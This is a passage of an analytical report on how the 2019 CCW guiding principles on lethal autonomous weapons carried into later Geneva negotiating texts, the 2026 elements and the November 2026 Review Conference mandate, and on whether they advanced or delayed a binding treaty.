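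Neither side appears to have invoked the 2019 text in public. Anthropic could have quoted (b), on human responsibility, or (g). The Pentagon could have quoted (a), since its demand for every lawful use assumes that existing law sets sufficient limits. The court papers may contain a reference to the text, but the reported arguments are about retaliation, reliability and military need. The lack of public references is more telling here than it would be for a secret weapons review, because the dispute was public, it concerned the human role in the use of force, and lawyers on both sides had every reason to cite any agreed standard that might help them.

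## How much of the 2019 text survives in later negotiating texts?

The guiding principles are far more visible in the Geneva negotiating texts than in contracts or manuals. Delegates who need consensus have a strong incentive to reuse sentences everyone has already accepted. They did this with principles (a) to (e), which have recognisable successors in the 2025 and 2026 drafts. Parts of principle (g) also survive, but the other five principles have largely disappeared. The newer texts also define the weapons, prohibit some and limit how armed forces may use the rest, and most of that material came from other sources.

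### The 2022 proposal and the 2023 report

*Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) is the easiest of the later texts to trace, because it gives the sources of many of its sentences in brackets. The paper, submitted jointly by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, repeats all eleven principles word for word in its preamble. The main part contains thirty source notes, only five of which name a guiding principle, one each for (b), (c), (e), (f) and (g). Most of the others refer to the main text of the GGE's 2018 and 2019 reports.

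Those reports were more useful to the drafters because they are more specific. Principle (c) recommends that human–machine interaction should ensure lawful use, but it doesn't explain how. The six governments took practical advice from the 2019 report about testing weapons rigorously, training the people who use them, and giving those people controls they can readily understand. Delegates negotiated that report alongside the principles, so the two are closely related, but treating the report's wording as part of "the 2019 text" would overstate the principles' influence.

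Principles (h) to (k) appear only in the preamble of the 2022 paper. This is unsurprising for (i), (j) and (k), which mostly concern the conduct of the talks. It is more surprising for (h), on using the technology to uphold the law, because the United States had argued hard for that idea. The paper does mention one of the United States' favourite examples, munitions that deactivate themselves, but as a safeguard against unintended attacks. The terms it uses (self-destruct, self-deactivation, self-neutralisation) come from the CCW's rules on landmines, which predate the debate on autonomous weapons.

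The GGE's 2023 report is much shorter. At the March 2026 session, Pakistan's delegate recalled that as the group was finishing the report, at one or two in the morning, delegates asked one another whether they could live with each passage and ended up "deleting almost everything" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript).

The states kept important provisions. They agreed that armed forces need control over these weapons to comply with international law, although they did not put the word "human" before "control". They agreed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

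Later in 2023 the High Contracting Parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the work and drafted the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a first full version for that year's talks, dated November 2024, and several revisions.

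### The principles in the December 2025 draft

The rolling text that the GGE on LAWS had reached by 18 December 2025 has five numbered parts, and principle (b) returns almost intact in the fifth, at V.1. Under V.1, responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and the sentence about considering this across a weapon's life cycle differs from the original by one letter. The opening is better than the original because it names states, parties to a conflict and individuals, whereas principle (b) said that human responsibility "must be retained" without specifying whose. The six governments had used nearly the same opening in 2022, so this improvement did not come from the principles.

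V.2 ends with the same sixteen words as principle (d), including the phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control", and a match this long is almost certainly borrowed. The first half of V.2, on individual accountability, closely follows a passage in the GGE's 2019 report. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed V.1 in March 2026 and, commenting on V.2, insisted that chains of command must always be human.

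Principle (a) becomes II.4, under which humanitarian law "applies fully to the development and use" of these weapons. The principle had referred to their "potential" development and use. Dropping "potential" was a small change that reflected events since 2019, when Russia could still argue that no working models existed. An adjacent paragraph extends humanitarian law to weapons of the past, the present and the future, a formula from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

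The wording of principle (e) is easy to recognise in IV.1 of the draft, on legal reviews, but both follow Article 36 of Additional Protocol I so closely that the similarity is weak evidence that the draft borrowed from the principle. The draft was also softer, since it listed reviews among the things that states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations, whereas (e) used "must".

Principle (c) changed the most. In III.6 the neutral term "human–machine interaction" gives way to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the word the United States had wanted in 2019 to the one it had resisted. The structure is still that of (c). People play some part in the use of the weapon, their part ensures compliance with international law, and its extent depends on the context. But III.7 then lists what states should do about it:

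- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
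- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Richard Moyes had called principle (c) a placeholder for more substantial work, and III.7 is roughly the work he had in mind. An officer who sends out a drone to hunt armoured vehicles would learn from (c) only that the context matters, but could get some guidance from III.7, such as to set a boundary and a time limit.

Principle (g), on assessing and reducing risks, no longer has its own paragraph, but parts of it survive in clauses on realistic testing, biased data and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). Moyes had thought (g) the most promising of the eleven principles because states could read it broadly. The drafters replaced it with a list of particular risks, which is clearer but does not give anyone a general duty to look for other risks.

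The December draft has no equivalent of principle (f), which covers hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation. Under one clause, states are not to make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but this would not cover a lawful drone that terrorists steal. The drafters probably dropped (f) because they organised the text around humanitarian law, which governs how a force fights and has little to do with who else might obtain its weapons.

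Principles (h) and (j) have no successor either. The only counterpart to (k), which called the CCW an appropriate framework, is a phrase in square brackets that would confine the definition to the scope of the convention. That phrase limits what the text covers but does not recommend the CCW as a place to negotiate. No clause repeats the warning in (i) against treating machines as human, though II.3 makes the related point that humanitarian law imposes obligations on people and states, "not on machines".

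The table also includes the elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026. The evidence for these elements is mainly the chair's summary and what delegations and campaigners said about the text.

| Principle | 2022 proposal | December 2025 draft | 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Humanitarian law applies | Repeated | II.4, slightly shortened | Kept |
| (b) Human responsibility | Repeated and credited to (b) | V.1, nearly word for word | Responsibility and accountability kept |
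| (c) Human–machine interaction | Repeated and credited to (c) | III.6 and III.7, greatly expanded | Kept as control and human judgement, with less detail |
| (d) Accountability and command | Similar wording from the 2019 report | V.2, ending identical | Accountability kept |
| (e) Legal determination on new weapons | Repeated and credited to (e) | IV.1, with "should" | Paragraph 37, with "must" |
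| (f) Security and proliferation | Repeated in part and credited to (f) | None | No sign of one |
| (g) Risk assessment | Repeated and credited to (g) | Spread over several clauses | Risk measures kept; references to design and development removed |
| (h) Technology that helps compliance | Preamble only | None | No sign of one |
| (i) No anthropomorphism | Preamble only | None, though II.3 is related | No sign of one |
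| (j) Peaceful uses | Preamble only | None | No sign of one |
| (k) CCW as framework | Preamble only | Bracketed phrase on scope | Definition made within the CCW framework |

The missing principles remain in the talks as national positions, which is what they were before 2018. At a preparatory meeting a week after the GGE adopted its report, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject, as in (k), and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, as in (h), according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

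### A definition at last

Unlike the 2019 principles, paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements defines autonomous weapons. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, examines the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The paragraph describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and other technical parts "operating together". Together they must be "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it and attacking it with fatal results, without the operator intervening.

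Sari calls this a mixed success. The December draft required a "functionally integrated" combination, and the June 2026 version, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), kept that idea. He reads this to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would have fallen outside the definition.

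"Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can be sure in advance what belongs to the "weapon". In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

He also worries about the word "capable". If the definition covers a sensor because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon, a state might have to conduct a legal review of the sensor under Article 36, even though it is not itself a weapon. It is unclear whether the delegations intended this. Such a result would be odd, because (e) left the scope of reviews unchanged, and the definition might widen it although nobody designed it to.

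The chair tried to settle some of these doubts before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, he said for the record that whether a system meets the definition depends on its capability, not its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation, rather than a category within which the machine chooses. So a drone an officer sends against one column of tanks seems to fall outside the definition, while a drone that looks for any tanks in a valley falls within it.

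This distinction comes from American policy. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has treated a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The six governments used a similar test in 2022. They took the passage containing the three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage", from the GGE's 2019 report. The guiding principles contain neither the distinction nor the three verbs.

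### Where the prohibitions and limits came from

The prohibitions in the December draft are new wording for the GGE, but the rules they state already bound armies. The draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. It also bans the use of those whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. The 2022 paper credits an earlier version of the general ban to the declaration of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in 2021. Principle (e) implies that international law might forbid some weapons, but it does not identify any.

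The limits on targets, duration and area are harder to trace to the 2019 text. They may come from principle (g), since the 2022 paper lists them as examples of ways to reduce the risk of unintended attacks in a section that opens with that principle. But the paper credits (g) only for the opening sentence and gives no source for the limits. In May 2021 the ICRC had recommended similar limits, on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, as part of its case for new binding rules. The idea was therefore circulating among states that wanted a treaty as well as those that did not.

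The six governments used principle (g) as a convenient heading, but the content they put under it probably came from elsewhere. The rolling text later moved the limits from the part on risk to the part on human judgement and control. The wording also became firmer. In 2022 mitigation "can include" such measures, while by December 2025 states "should ensure" that the people responsible can control the weapon's effects, including by limiting its operation.

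### The last session, September 2026

The 2019 principles nearly served as a model for the form of the 2026 outcome. In March the chair suggested either placing the elements in the conclusions of the GGE's report or annexing them, as the parties had done with the principles in 2019. Pakistan preferred an annex because it wanted to preserve the substance and remembered the night in 2023 when text was deleted. Belgium also feared losing substance. Russia wanted the elements in the conclusions, without subsections. They went into their own subsection of the conclusions.

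The first draft report, which UNODA dates to 7 July, was stronger than the December draft in one respect, because paragraph 39(c) required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A system is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if people can understand why it did it. The December draft contained none of the four terms. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to their removal, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that other participants also wanted them restored.

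The ICRC analysed that draft shortly before the final session in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called the elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and said states must not weaken the definition, the prohibitions, the detailed measures on human control in paragraph 36, or the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability.

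It also pointed out that states had already removed a restriction found in earlier versions, which limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, so a machine that selected it as a target might strike it after they had got off. This risk is much lower with a tank. The ICRC wanted both this restriction and a ban on weapons that target people, but the July draft contained neither.

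Several delegations opposed the predictability clause during the session. Singapore's delegate said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising questions about the standard required, according to a United Nations transcript. Their questions were reasonable, because no machine is perfectly predictable and the draft set no threshold. Peru, by contrast, listed reliability, predictability and traceability among the provisions it most wanted to keep, according to another United Nations transcript. The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end, and a United Nations transcript shows him introducing it for a first reading.

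On Friday evening the chair suspended the formal meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a conference run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dated the agreement to Saturday and reported that 128 countries had agreed. That is the convention's whole membership, so the figure means that no party objected, not that 128 delegations were in the room.

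The Washington Post is the main source for what happened on the last day, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises its account. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, with the cameras off and civil society observers outside. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), also drawing on the Post's story, adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

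They reportedly removed three safeguards: the requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably, the reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. In a separate account that IANS also summarises, Human Rights Watch says that traceability, explainability and references to the design and development of the weapons were also removed, and that the legal framework was narrowed from international law in general to humanitarian law.

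The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Even so, its story is well supported. Austria publicly told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria wants a treaty and was disappointed, but it made the statement in front of the governments concerned and still called the result a solid basis.

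### What each deletion removed

The loss of the predictability clause is serious, though the text still contains something close to it. In den Bosch's summary includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which resembles the December draft. The July draft also banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and no account of the last night mentions the ban's removal. The ICRC had wanted the ban and the predictability clause to work together. If a drone mistook tractors for tanks once in every few hundred cases, for reasons its makers couldn't explain, a commander might still claim to anticipate its effects, on average, within a small area. Requiring the drone to be reliable and explainable would have raised the question of whether the army should have it at all.

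The deletion on human review is harder to assess, because the press description may make the draft sound stricter than it was. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty described paragraph 36 as providing for oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human could assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. The provision she described is close to the December wording and is probably at least part of what the Post's sources meant. It would not have required a person to approve every target. Such a rule would contradict the definition, since a weapon that waits for approval of each target isn't selecting and engaging targets without intervention.

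If this reading is right, the United States and Russia removed people's duty to consider how the law applies to what the machine would choose. That is a smaller change than abolishing human approval of targets, but the deleted text was one of the few places where the draft described what "judgement" consists of.

The wording on judgement and control also shifted. Docherty had asked the group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control", and on the last day Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses that order, it leaves out the exact phrase "human control", as the GGE's 2019 report did.

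凤凰网 notes that the deleted clauses resemble provisions of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, which was still awaiting its replacement in late September. The American position can still be consistent, because a government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes but can't do the same with an international standard. Russia has long held that each state should choose its own methods of control. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank quoted in the same article, sees the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight converging with Russia's distrust of Western-led rules.

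### Is the result weaker than the 2019 text?

None of the eleven principles from 2019 mentions predictability or reliability. Deleting the references to them therefore made the elements weaker than the July draft, but no weaker than the 2019 text on these two points.

The 2026 elements seem to have no express reference to ethics. The opening sentence of the 2019 text included "relevant ethical perspectives" among the things that should guide the GGE, and the six governments repeated this in 2022. The December draft went further by calling for armed forces to have "due regard for ethical considerations" when they use the weapons, but that wording is now gone.

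Even so, little has been lost since 2019, because the old sentence was addressed to delegates in a meeting and placed no obligations on anyone who fights. The December draft also had a separate clause, long established in humanitarian law, that keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In March, Belgium's delegate treated public conscience and ethics as much the same. Nobody has reported that the clause was removed, so the text may still cover ethics in this older wording.

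Two other losses deserve more attention because they concern the principles themselves. Principles (a) and (g) both refer to the development of weapons, and (g) also covers their design. If the adopted text mostly covers use, a company that builds a badly designed drone will be less accountable than it was on paper in 2019. The chair's summary still mentions measures at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so the loss is not total.

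Principle (c) also required compliance with "applicable international law, in particular" humanitarian law. Docherty had defended this phrase on 1 September because it leaves room for human rights law, and she cited the guiding principles as a precedent for it. An agreed text is supposed to help by giving people a baseline to defend, but the chair's summary did not keep the phrase. In the summary, control and human judgement ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which would leave out a police force that used the same drone in peacetime.

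In most other respects, the 2026 elements go well beyond the 2019 text. They define the weapons, prohibit some uses and describe the human role in more detail than principle (c) did. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but still considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

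### Turkey's reservation

The later text also uses the word "must" more often than the principles did. Before its adoption, Turkey's delegate listed at least six paragraphs that used the word, including paragraph 37 on legal reviews, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey could accept them because it understood each "must" to reflect obligations that states already had, not to create new ones, and the text to apply to each state only as far as that state's own obligations went.

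This matters for Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I and so has no treaty duty to review new weapons. It also said it would not accept the paragraphs as proof of customary law. It denied that "control" and "human judgment" set any standard beyond existing humanitarian law, or that they require constant direct control at every phase of an operation. It declared that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research, development and industry. This resembles principle (j), but is wide enough to protect arms makers, whereas (j) protected peaceful technology.

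A statement by one government doesn't bind the others, and a state that wants a treaty could read the same paragraphs more generously. But Turkey was right on the main point. A report by a group of experts cannot create legal obligations, however often it uses "must", and the mandate had deliberately left the nature of any future instrument open. Principle (e) included the same limitation in its opening phrase, whereas in 2026 Turkey had to state it separately.

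The GGE recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". It copied this condition word for word from the one the High Contracting Parties had attached to the guiding principles in 2019.

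## Did the principles bring a binding treaty closer or delay it?

The Seventh Review Conference endorsed the 2026 elements in November, seven years after the CCW parties endorsed the guiding principles. States still have no treaty on autonomous weapons and have not agreed to negotiate one. The principles may have helped states agree on the elements, or given reluctant governments a way to avoid negotiating a treaty.

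The argument that the principles brought a treaty closer is that states need some agreement before they can write one, and the eleven paragraphs they agreed on in 2019 gave them a start. Delegates could reuse those paragraphs without reopening old arguments, and the parties could ask the GGE for a little more each time they renewed its mandate. Egypt called non-binding norms "interim steps", which fits this view. The argument holds only if later mandates went further than earlier ones and the principles were part of the reason.

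The opposing argument is that the principles substituted for a treaty. Governments under public pressure over "killer robots" could point to an agreement without giving up any weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* says the August 2019 session, which ran until three in the morning, ended in a "minimalistic" document, and attributes most of the difficulty to Russia and the United States. On this view, principle (k) added to the delay, because calling the CCW "an appropriate framework" helped to keep the subject in a forum where any one party can block a decision. Slow progress alone doesn't prove this argument, which also requires that treaty supporters would have pushed harder, or moved to another forum, if 2019 had produced no agreement.

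### From the principles to "elements of an instrument"

The GGE spent 2020 and 2021 trying to clarify, consider and develop a framework for autonomous weapons, and was due to report to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. It could not agree on a report and instead produced a chairperson's summary of the discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

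The conference extended the talks by one year, with ten days of meetings in 2022, and asked the GGE to consider proposals and develop possible measures by consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* said this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed after eight years of discussions. In July 2022 the GGE agreed on a report, but Stop Killer Robots (2022) complained that it contained no prohibitions, regulations or other measures, although dozens of states had sent in detailed proposals. The campaign blamed a deadlock led by Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February.

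The record of these years weakens the argument that the principles were a first step toward a treaty. Delegations had eleven agreed principles and a mandate to develop them, yet they produced almost nothing. The agreed language may have been useful for drafting, but it did not make Russia any more willing to let drafting proceed.

In November 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument is a document that states adopt, so this mandate was an advance: the GGE now had to write possible provisions as well as discuss the subject. The mandate left open whether the document would be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the wording at United Nations consultations and called it "a carefully crafted formula", in a speech published by the Permanent Representation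 of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

The rest of the formula included a reference to "the example of existing Protocols", all of which are binding, for treaty supporters, and "other options" for their opponents. The GGE was also to build upon its own "recommendations and conclusions". That phrase covers the guiding principles, which the GGE had recommended in 2019, and everything else it had agreed on, but the mandate does not name the principles.

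Even the United States, which opposed a treaty, wrote in its 2024 submission to the United Nations that the mandate "clearly orients the GGE's work towards the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". The mandates had therefore become more ambitious, as proponents of the first-step argument say. It is much less clear that the principles were the reason, since they already existed during the failures of 2021 and 2022. One change by November 2023 was that the subject had reached the General Assembly.

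### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, two weeks before the CCW parties agreed on the new mandate. The timing suggests that the vote put pressure on the CCW. A state that blocked everything in the CCW now risked losing control of the subject to the Assembly. The spread of drones in Ukraine probably added to the pressure.

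The committee has voted on a resolution every year since:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | States should hold informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW parties should work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
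| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | CCW parties should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The resolutions' requests became much stronger, while the number of supporters hardly changed. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined it in voting no, and China abstained.

None of these requests mentions the guiding principles. The 2025 request, which Stop Killer Robots quotes, refers to the elements the GGE was then drafting, and the 2026 request refers to negotiations.

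The 2026 request also bears on principle (k). The Assembly can open treaty negotiations itself by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states, none of them nuclear powers, adopted the next year. On autonomous weapons, it asked the CCW to negotiate instead. The states that voted for this chose the CCW knowing that Russia or the United States could block negotiations there.

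### How many states want a treaty?

The 163 votes were not necessarily for a treaty, because "an instrument" could be non-binding. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) takes the best-known count of treaty supporters, 130 countries, from a monitoring website. The CCW has 128 parties, and several of them oppose a treaty, so some of the 130 must be outside the convention and have no vote in it.

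Fewer states voice support for a binding treaty at the meetings themselves. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count as 98 halfway through the November conference. Fewer still have said that the GGE's text is good enough to start from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries said so jointly in September 2025, and that the total had passed 70 a year later.

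Some of this support is older than the principles. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from that November's talks that a majority of states already considered a binding instrument the best option, nine months before the GGE's first list of principles. So the principles did not create the majority, and they don't seem to have satisfied it, since more governments have called for a treaty since 2019.

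### Why some states see no need for one

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the conference's documents, summarises the current US position, set out in a working paper of 4 November 2026. The United States prefers a non-binding instrument because states could revise it easily as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the instrument by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

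This position is firmer than the American one of 2023, when the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument and pointed to basic disagreements in the GGE. That objection left open the possibility of negotiating later, but a government that considers a non-binding text better in principle has no reason to negotiate a binding one.

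Governments can usually revise a policy or a set of principles much faster than they can amend a treaty. The Pentagon replaced its directive on autonomous weapons after ten years and received orders to rewrite it again three years later. But this flexibility also makes it easier for governments to weaken a text. The ICRC sees a need for new limits and wants a protocol to close two gaps, one on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and the other on weapons that target people.

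On the last day of the September session, Turkey's delegate said that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate said any document should remain "a framework capturing areas of convergence among states". Russia considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

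日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's 2024 submission ruled out developing lethal weapons with no human involvement, but asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions. Japan considered it essential that the states with the most advanced technology take part and that the rules be made by consensus. If it joined a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States, Japan would accept limits that did not apply to three armed neighbours or its main ally.

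That is the most serious argument for staying with the CCW, and it would apply even without principle (k). A treaty can influence states that don't join it, as the landmine ban influenced the United States, so the argument isn't decisive. But a government whose neighbors stay outside the treaty may not want to rely on that influence.

These positions give some support to the argument that the principles became a substitute for a treaty. Turkey's "framework capturing areas of convergence" fairly describes the 2019 principles, and the United States would like another non-binding text. Both can cite the principles as a precedent for stopping short of a treaty, and the United States has already used them to argue for keeping the subject in the GGE. However, the American and Russian objections to a treaty are older than the principles, so the principles at most made those objections easier to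 defend.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November with several proposals for the GGE's next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. Their draft would have built on the GGE's conclusions, especially the 2026 elements, so the treaty's supporters now had a more useful starting point than the principles. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a compromise deadline of 2028.

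| | Outcome | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

The most detailed account of the week comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold plainly supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but he quotes the successive drafts. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and then its main verb and its object both changed:

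1. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Delegates were unsure what this meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.
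3. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
4. At about two in the morning the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

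Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

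The loss of the word "protocol" from the mandate probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate", which got most of the attention. Delegates who draft an instrument line by line, each with a veto, are negotiating even if the mandate uses another verb. A mandate for a protocol would have settled that the result should be binding. The majority gave that up during the night to win the support of Russia and the United States, and then lost "negotiate" as well. The parties had already used the replacement verb in 2021, when they asked the GGE to "elaborate" possible measures.

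According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the adopted final document gives the GGE two years to produce an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, and how states can carry them out. The GGE will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

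The document also records that the parties at the conference could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the introductory part of their final declaration, and did not formally review how the convention was working.

Opinions of the result depend a good deal on what people compare it with. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward", though a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations sent a strong signal. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere.

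The Swiss position is defensible if the result is compared with 2023, because the GGE's task has grown from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. But the result is poor compared with what most of the parties wanted. A recommendation for a binding protocol needs consensus in the GGE, and the parties would then have to agree to adopt the protocol, so the United States and Russia will have at least two more chances to refuse.

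### What if there had been no principles?

If the parties had endorsed nothing in November 2019, the outcome inside the CCW would probably have been much the same. Russia and the United States opposed a treaty both before the principles were endorsed and in 2026, and they could have blocked one at any time in between. The convention has produced no protocol since 2003, so its difficulties are not limited to autonomous weapons.

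Without the principles, the GGE would have lacked a convenient set of sentences, but it could have found substitutes for most of them in existing law or its own reports. The 2022 joint proposal drew more on those sources than on the principles. The principles may have saved some drafting time, but drafting was not what held up the talks, so this would hardly have brought a treaty closer.

An outright failure in 2019 might have led to a treaty outside the CCW, but earlier failures did not always have that result. At the convention's Third Review Conference, in November 2006, the parties failed to agree on two subjects, and only one led to a treaty elsewhere. After five years of work, they could not agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines (United Nations' *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2008)), and no separate treaty on those mines followed. They also failed to agree to negotiate on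 cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway responded by inviting willing governments to separate talks, and they adopted a ban in 2008.

A failure in the CCW can allow states to act, but only if some government is ready to lead and enough others will accept a treaty without the main military powers. If the principles prevented such a failure in 2019, they could have deprived treaty supporters of an opportunity.

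The events of 2021 are the best available test. That year the GGE failed to agree on its report, and the Review Conference gave it only one more year of talks. Treaty supporters had good reason to leave, and principle (k) didn't prevent it, but no government opened separate treaty negotiations. Two years later the supporters went to the General Assembly, and by 2026 they were using it to ask the CCW for negotiations. If the failure in 2021 didn't produce a treaty elsewhere, a failure in 2019 probably wouldn't have either, especially since fewer states had called for a treaty at that point.

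The comparison is imperfect because a failure in 2019 would have come at a calmer time. By 2021 governments had spent two more years in the CCW, and the invasion of Ukraine soon afterwards made several European states more cautious about limiting their own weapons. The principles may therefore have delayed a move to the General Assembly by a year or two, but this is a guess, and the Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations either.

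Evidence of private discussions could change this assessment. If Austria or Brazil had found a host and enough partners for separate talks in 2019, but dropped the plan because the principles made the CCW look productive, the principles would have delayed a treaty by years. There is no public evidence of such a plan, and in October 2026 both countries were still asking for a protocol inside the CCW.

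## How do the voluntary commitments on frontier AI differ in design?

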